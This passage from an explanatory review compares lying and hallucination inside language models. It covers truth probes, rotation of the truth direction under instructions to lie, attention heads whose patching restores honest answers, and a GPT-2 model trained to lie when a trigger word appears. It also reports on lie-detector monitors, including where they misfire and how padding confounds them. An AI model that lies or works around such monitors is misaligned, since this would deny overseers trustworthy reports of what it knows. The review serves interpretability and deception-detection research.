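| Mistral-7B | Question and reply | 65% | 83% | 19% |

In all three models, probes trained on sentences alone detected far more lies than misleading statements. Training on dialogue narrowed the gap in Llama and Gemma and reversed it in Mistral. However, the dialogue-trained Mistral probe classified only 61% of ordinary test statements correctly, so its results are weak evidence.

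Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have learned to detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may also have learned to detect whether a reply correctly answers the question. The remark about LEDs is true, but it does not answer the question of what industry Broadcom works in. A probe that detects failures to answer correctly would flag it, and would also flag an honest reply based on a misunderstanding of the question.

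## Lying and hallucinating compared in one model

Yang and colleagues analysed lies and hallucinations in the same models with the same methods, which makes theirs the most direct comparison so far. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B four tasks: lying on instruction, agreeing with a mistaken user, answering questions they tend to get wrong, and describing a table from another person's seat. In the first three tasks, the model mostly has to say whether a statement such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true.

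### Sorting answers and measuring rotation

To find hallucinations, Yang and colleagues asked each question ten times under an ordinary prompt. They counted a question as known if at least eight answers were right and as hallucinated if at least eight were wrong. Questions in between belong to neither group.

For true-or-false questions, this rule excludes most pure guesses. A model guessing at random would be wrong at least eight times in ten only about 5.5% of the time ((45 + 10 + 1)/1,024). The hallucinated group is therefore probably mostly false beliefs, plus statements on which an unsure model leans towards the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' rule thus selects fairly stable wrong answers, although they suggest that hallucination reflects unstable or incomplete knowledge.

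At each layer, they computed the mean shift between true and false statements in two conditions and took the cosine between the two shifts. For lying, the conditions are an honest prompt and a lying prompt, with the same statements. For hallucination, they are known and hallucinated questions, with the same prompt. If cₗ is the cosine at layer l, the rotation is

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with layer i in the first half of the model and layer j in the second half

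Directions that start out parallel and end up opposite give r = 2, and directions that keep the same angle give 0.

### Two stages in a lie

In Llama's early and middle layers, true and false statements separate along nearly the same direction under both prompts. From about layer 9 of 32, the directions for the two prompts diverge, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

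Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, found the same reversal in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, using probes on single attention heads. Before about layer 23, many probes trained under an honest prompt also worked under a lying prompt, with up to 90% accuracy. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes fell far below chance, to as low as 10%.

The cosines can't show whether the truth direction itself turns. Suppose a hidden state holds the truth of the statement in one coordinate, with strength s, and the planned answer in another, with strength g. Under the honest prompt, the two agree, and the mean shift points along (s, g). Under the lying prompt, they disagree, and it points along (s, −g). The cosine between the two is

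(s² − g²) / (s² + g²)

It equals 1 before the model has planned an answer (g = 0), 0 when g = s, and −0.8 when g = 3s. The mean shift seems to rotate, even though the first coordinate still encodes the truth in the same way. The instruction to lie has the same effect here as the word "not" had on truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences.

A probe trained on both honest and lying runs could test this account in the late layers. In the secret-bit game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, such a probe still recovered the truth from later layers while the model lied, which favours the view that the truth persists alongside the planned answer.

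Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, examined the change with other tools. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge whether statements were true after a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. Linear probes could predict the instructed verdict in all three conditions, most accurately near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. But after the deceptive instruction, the instructed verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could predict it by reading either the truth or the planned answer.

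Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into features. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and neutral instructions kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. The average under the deceptive instruction moved sharply away from them between layers 10 and 16, and a few features switched on or off. These averages combine true and false statements, so they show what the instruction adds to every hidden state, but not whether the truth direction has reversed. The shift may reflect the instruction alone, since *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes can distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when they read inserted replies that state no answer.

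### Rotation without deceit

In the seating task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and a plant stands on Alice's left. The control question is which side Alice sees the plant on, and the other question is which side Bob sees it on. "Right" is the honest and correct answer for Bob, but the direction that separates left from right still rotates almost as much as the truth direction does when the model lies.

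| Task | Prompts | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Seating task | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

Rotation seems to appear whenever the model's answer is the opposite of a fact it has already worked out, whatever the reason. A monitor that treated rotation as a sign of deceit would therefore flag a model for correctly describing Bob's mistaken view.

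The p-values come from a test that shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and measured the rotation each time. They complicate the account in the main text, which groups sycophancy with lying and treats hallucination as the exception. Shuffled labels often produced as much rotation as the real sycophancy labels, but the real hallucination labels produced significantly more than shuffled ones. Because r is the largest drop between any two layers, it can also be high by chance. Even trials where the model failed to lie had an average r of 1.03, although these came from only six prompts.

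### Why hallucination looks different

True and false statements separated less clearly for questions on which the model hallucinated. When Yang and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the directions of greatest variation, the points in later layers formed curves instead of two clusters on a line. They conclude that no single direction describes these cases well and that the cosine is less informative here.

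The plots are only weak evidence that a linear signal is missing. Long and colleagues made similar plots for two sets of varied, less tidy claims. True and false statements overlapped completely, but linear probes could still partly separate them. The directions of greatest variation may mostly reflect topic and wording.

The comparison also uses the same statements whether the model is honest or lying, so those two directions start out nearly parallel. But known and hallucinated questions involve different statements, which may differ in topic and difficulty. A fairer control would compare easy and hard statements that the model gets right, to see how much the direction changes when the model makes no errors.

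If the model firmly believes a false statement, a direction that represents belief should reverse as soon as the belief forms, without the parallel stage seen in lies. The cosine might then fall from about 0 to −0.9, giving r = 0.9 even though the model has no truth to override. The reported average of 0.881 would fit that pattern, but it would also fit a fall from 0.9 to 0, so the average alone can't show which occurred.

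### Attention heads that produce the lie

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues ran the model on honest prompts and replaced the output of selected attention heads with their average output during lying. Most single heads had little effect, but a few, concentrated in layers 13 to 15, strongly shifted the answer towards the lie. As they replaced more of the most influential heads at once, up to 30, the answer and the rotation changed together. Replacing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either.

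This shows that the same heads contribute to both the lie and the rotation, but Yang and colleagues avoid claiming that rotation causes lying. If the late-layer direction partly reflects the planned answer, anything that changes the answer must also change the rotation.

Huan and colleagues found that layers at a similar depth in the same Llama model are important for lying. A chat prompt contains a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. The model combines the subject of the question with the instruction to lie over these tokens, and the result reaches the last token at around layer 13. At intermediate layers, the hidden states at the formatting tokens already point to possible lies, such as "Sydney" for Australia's capital.

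Huan and colleagues then switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads. When told to lie, the model gave false answers only about as often as it made ordinary errors. Lying therefore seems to depend on a step that can be removed, and without it the model answers as it would have if it had not been told to lie. The experiment provides little evidence about hallucinations, because the model rarely made honest mistakes on the questions used.

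Campbell and colleagues also restored honest answers by copying the output of 46 heads from honest runs into lying ones. Accuracy on scientific facts rose from 4% to 83%, close to the honest model's 96%. On statements about inventions, it reached only 40%, compared with the honest model's 81%, so these heads do not account for every lie.

Pandey interprets such results as evidence that a model detects an error and then overrides it. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the attention heads most important for instructed lying were also among the most important for sycophancy. Pandey did not test hallucinations, where the model might never detect the error.

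Other evidence links hallucination to compliance, which would blur the contrast with lying. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse linear classifier on the activity of single neurons while six models answered trivia questions. The classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand to predict hallucinations. In Llama-3.3-70B, it was right in 83% of trivia cases and 97% of cases involving invented things, compared with 68% and 70% for randomly chosen neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was right in only 43% of cases involving invented things.

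When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give in to mistaken users and carry out harmful requests. They propose that the neurons encode a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth. On that view, a model is complying with the user both when it makes up an answer, which the question implicitly requests, and when it lies because it was explicitly told to. A probe trained on one behaviour could then work on the other by detecting compliance.

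However, they did not test lies, and neurons that affect several behaviours may function differently in each. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original experiments tested whether the classifier transferred between datasets, but not whether different datasets would select the same neurons.

### Lie detectors on made-up answers

The idea that a lie detector might also catch hallucinations goes back at least to *Representation Engineering* (2023). Its detector compares hidden states after instructions to be honest or dishonest and adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. The paper reports that the detector also picked up hallucinations and misleading statements, but supports this with examples and leaves a full evaluation to later work. The detector also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying.

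An informal follow-up built a similar detector for Mistral-7B and tested it on 143 pairs of questions. Each pair had one answerable question, such as the ingredients of a Caesar salad, and one unanswerable question, such as the ingredients of an invented potion. The detector gave made-up answers clearly lower honesty scores. But it also flagged fiction, working code and correct arithmetic, so it may react to anything other than recalling a familiar fact. Detectors for two other models, Phi-3 and Wizard-Vicuna 7B, did not separate made-up answers from factual ones.

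### A claim of perfect separation

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a measure that tells lies and hallucinations apart perfectly in Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. For each layer, Nyoma arranges the hidden states in a table H with one row per token and calculates its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which show how far the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. The residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

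RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma averages this over the layers. A high value means eight directions describe the hidden states poorly, which Nyoma interprets as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

The lies came from a role-play instruction, and Nyoma kept only facts that the model answered correctly when asked plainly.

| Model | Facts | Honest answers | Lies | Hallucinations |
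|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 |

In Phi-3-mini, every lie scored higher than every honest answer and every hallucination, giving an AUROC of 1 for both comparisons. The lies and honest answers are about the same facts, but the hallucinations are about different ones, and Nyoma does not say how many hallucinations there were. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hallucination figure comes from a separate comparison in which honest answers averaged 0.176. Nyoma acknowledges that the measure partly tracks uncertainty in this model.

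Prompt length is a more serious problem, because the role-play instruction makes the lying prompts longer. A table with eight rows or fewer always has a residual rank of 0. If all singular values were equal, 10 tokens would give 0.2 and 20 tokens would give 0.6, even if the model's stored knowledge were the same.

Nyoma checked for this on 20 geographical facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The honest average rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still below 0.238 for lies, and the AUROC stayed at 1. But repeated tokens probably have similar hidden states, so they should raise the residual rank less than the varied text of a role-play instruction. The check also left out hallucinations and Phi-3-mini. In a separate experiment, linear probes transferred from Qwen to Phi-3-mini with an AUROC of 0.96, but the same padding lowered it to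 nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

In a further experiment meant to separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another to give the same wrong answers without any trigger. The triggered lies had a residual rank of 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the second model's wrong answers. But the first model's honest answers scored almost the same, at 0.076. Only the condition with extra text in the prompt stands out, so the trigger alone might explain the difference.

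### One truth signal or different processes

Perhaps a model has one truth signal, which survives when the model lies and is weak, absent or wrong when it hallucinates. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that lying and hallucination arise from fundamentally different processes. The evidence on lying fits a surviving signal well, because the directions start out parallel and changing a few attention heads can restore the correct answer. There is much less evidence on hallucination, and it is mainly weaker separation among questions that the model gets wrong.

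The two views are also partly compatible. When a model lies, it may recall the answer as usual and then apply a general step that changes it, which it also seems to do in the seating task. When it hallucinates, the same recall process may return nothing useful or the wrong fact. Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer would fall between the two. Lying and hallucinating would then be different processes, but the model wouldn't need two representations of truth.

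A linear hallucination probe and a linear lie probe would not be interchangeable even if they shared a truth signal. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the model recalls a claim as true (+1) or false (−1), and another encodes its answer.

| Case | Recalled fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer about a true statement | +1 | +1 |
| Honest answer about a false statement | −1 | −1 |
| Lie about a true statement | +1 | −1 |
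| Lie about a false statement | −1 | +1 |
| Guess | about 0 | +1 or −1 |

No straight line separates the two honest answers from the two lies. A linear lie probe would have to read something else, such as the instruction or a separate signal for the mismatch between fact and answer.

Yang and colleagues found possible signs of both. Failed lies resembled successful ones along the direction from honest to lying runs, so this direction reflects the instruction. They resembled honest answers along the direction that separates successful from failed lies, which therefore reflects the outcome. A classifier using these two directions and the truth direction distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, or 77% with unfamiliar instructions (chance is 33%). A similar classifier trained on these instructed cases reached 68% in scenarios that gave the model an incentive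 to lie but no instruction to.

The experiment did not measure where hallucinations fall along these directions. If the outcome direction represents a mismatch with the model's beliefs, answers based on false beliefs should look like honest answers. If it represents factual error, they should look like successful lies.

No published study seems to have trained a hallucination probe and a lie probe on the same model's own answers and tested each on the other's examples. Al Zami and colleagues come close with their knowledge direction, which helped detect when some models falsely denied knowing something. But they did not test it on wrong answers given in good faith. Also, a classifier given only the text of the questions used to find this direction could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

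A direct test would also need reliable labels. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations designed to make models lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. In one situation, a star next to a wrong option leads the model to choose it, and the model then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie but acknowledge that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, its explanation would be a hallucination about its own reasoning.
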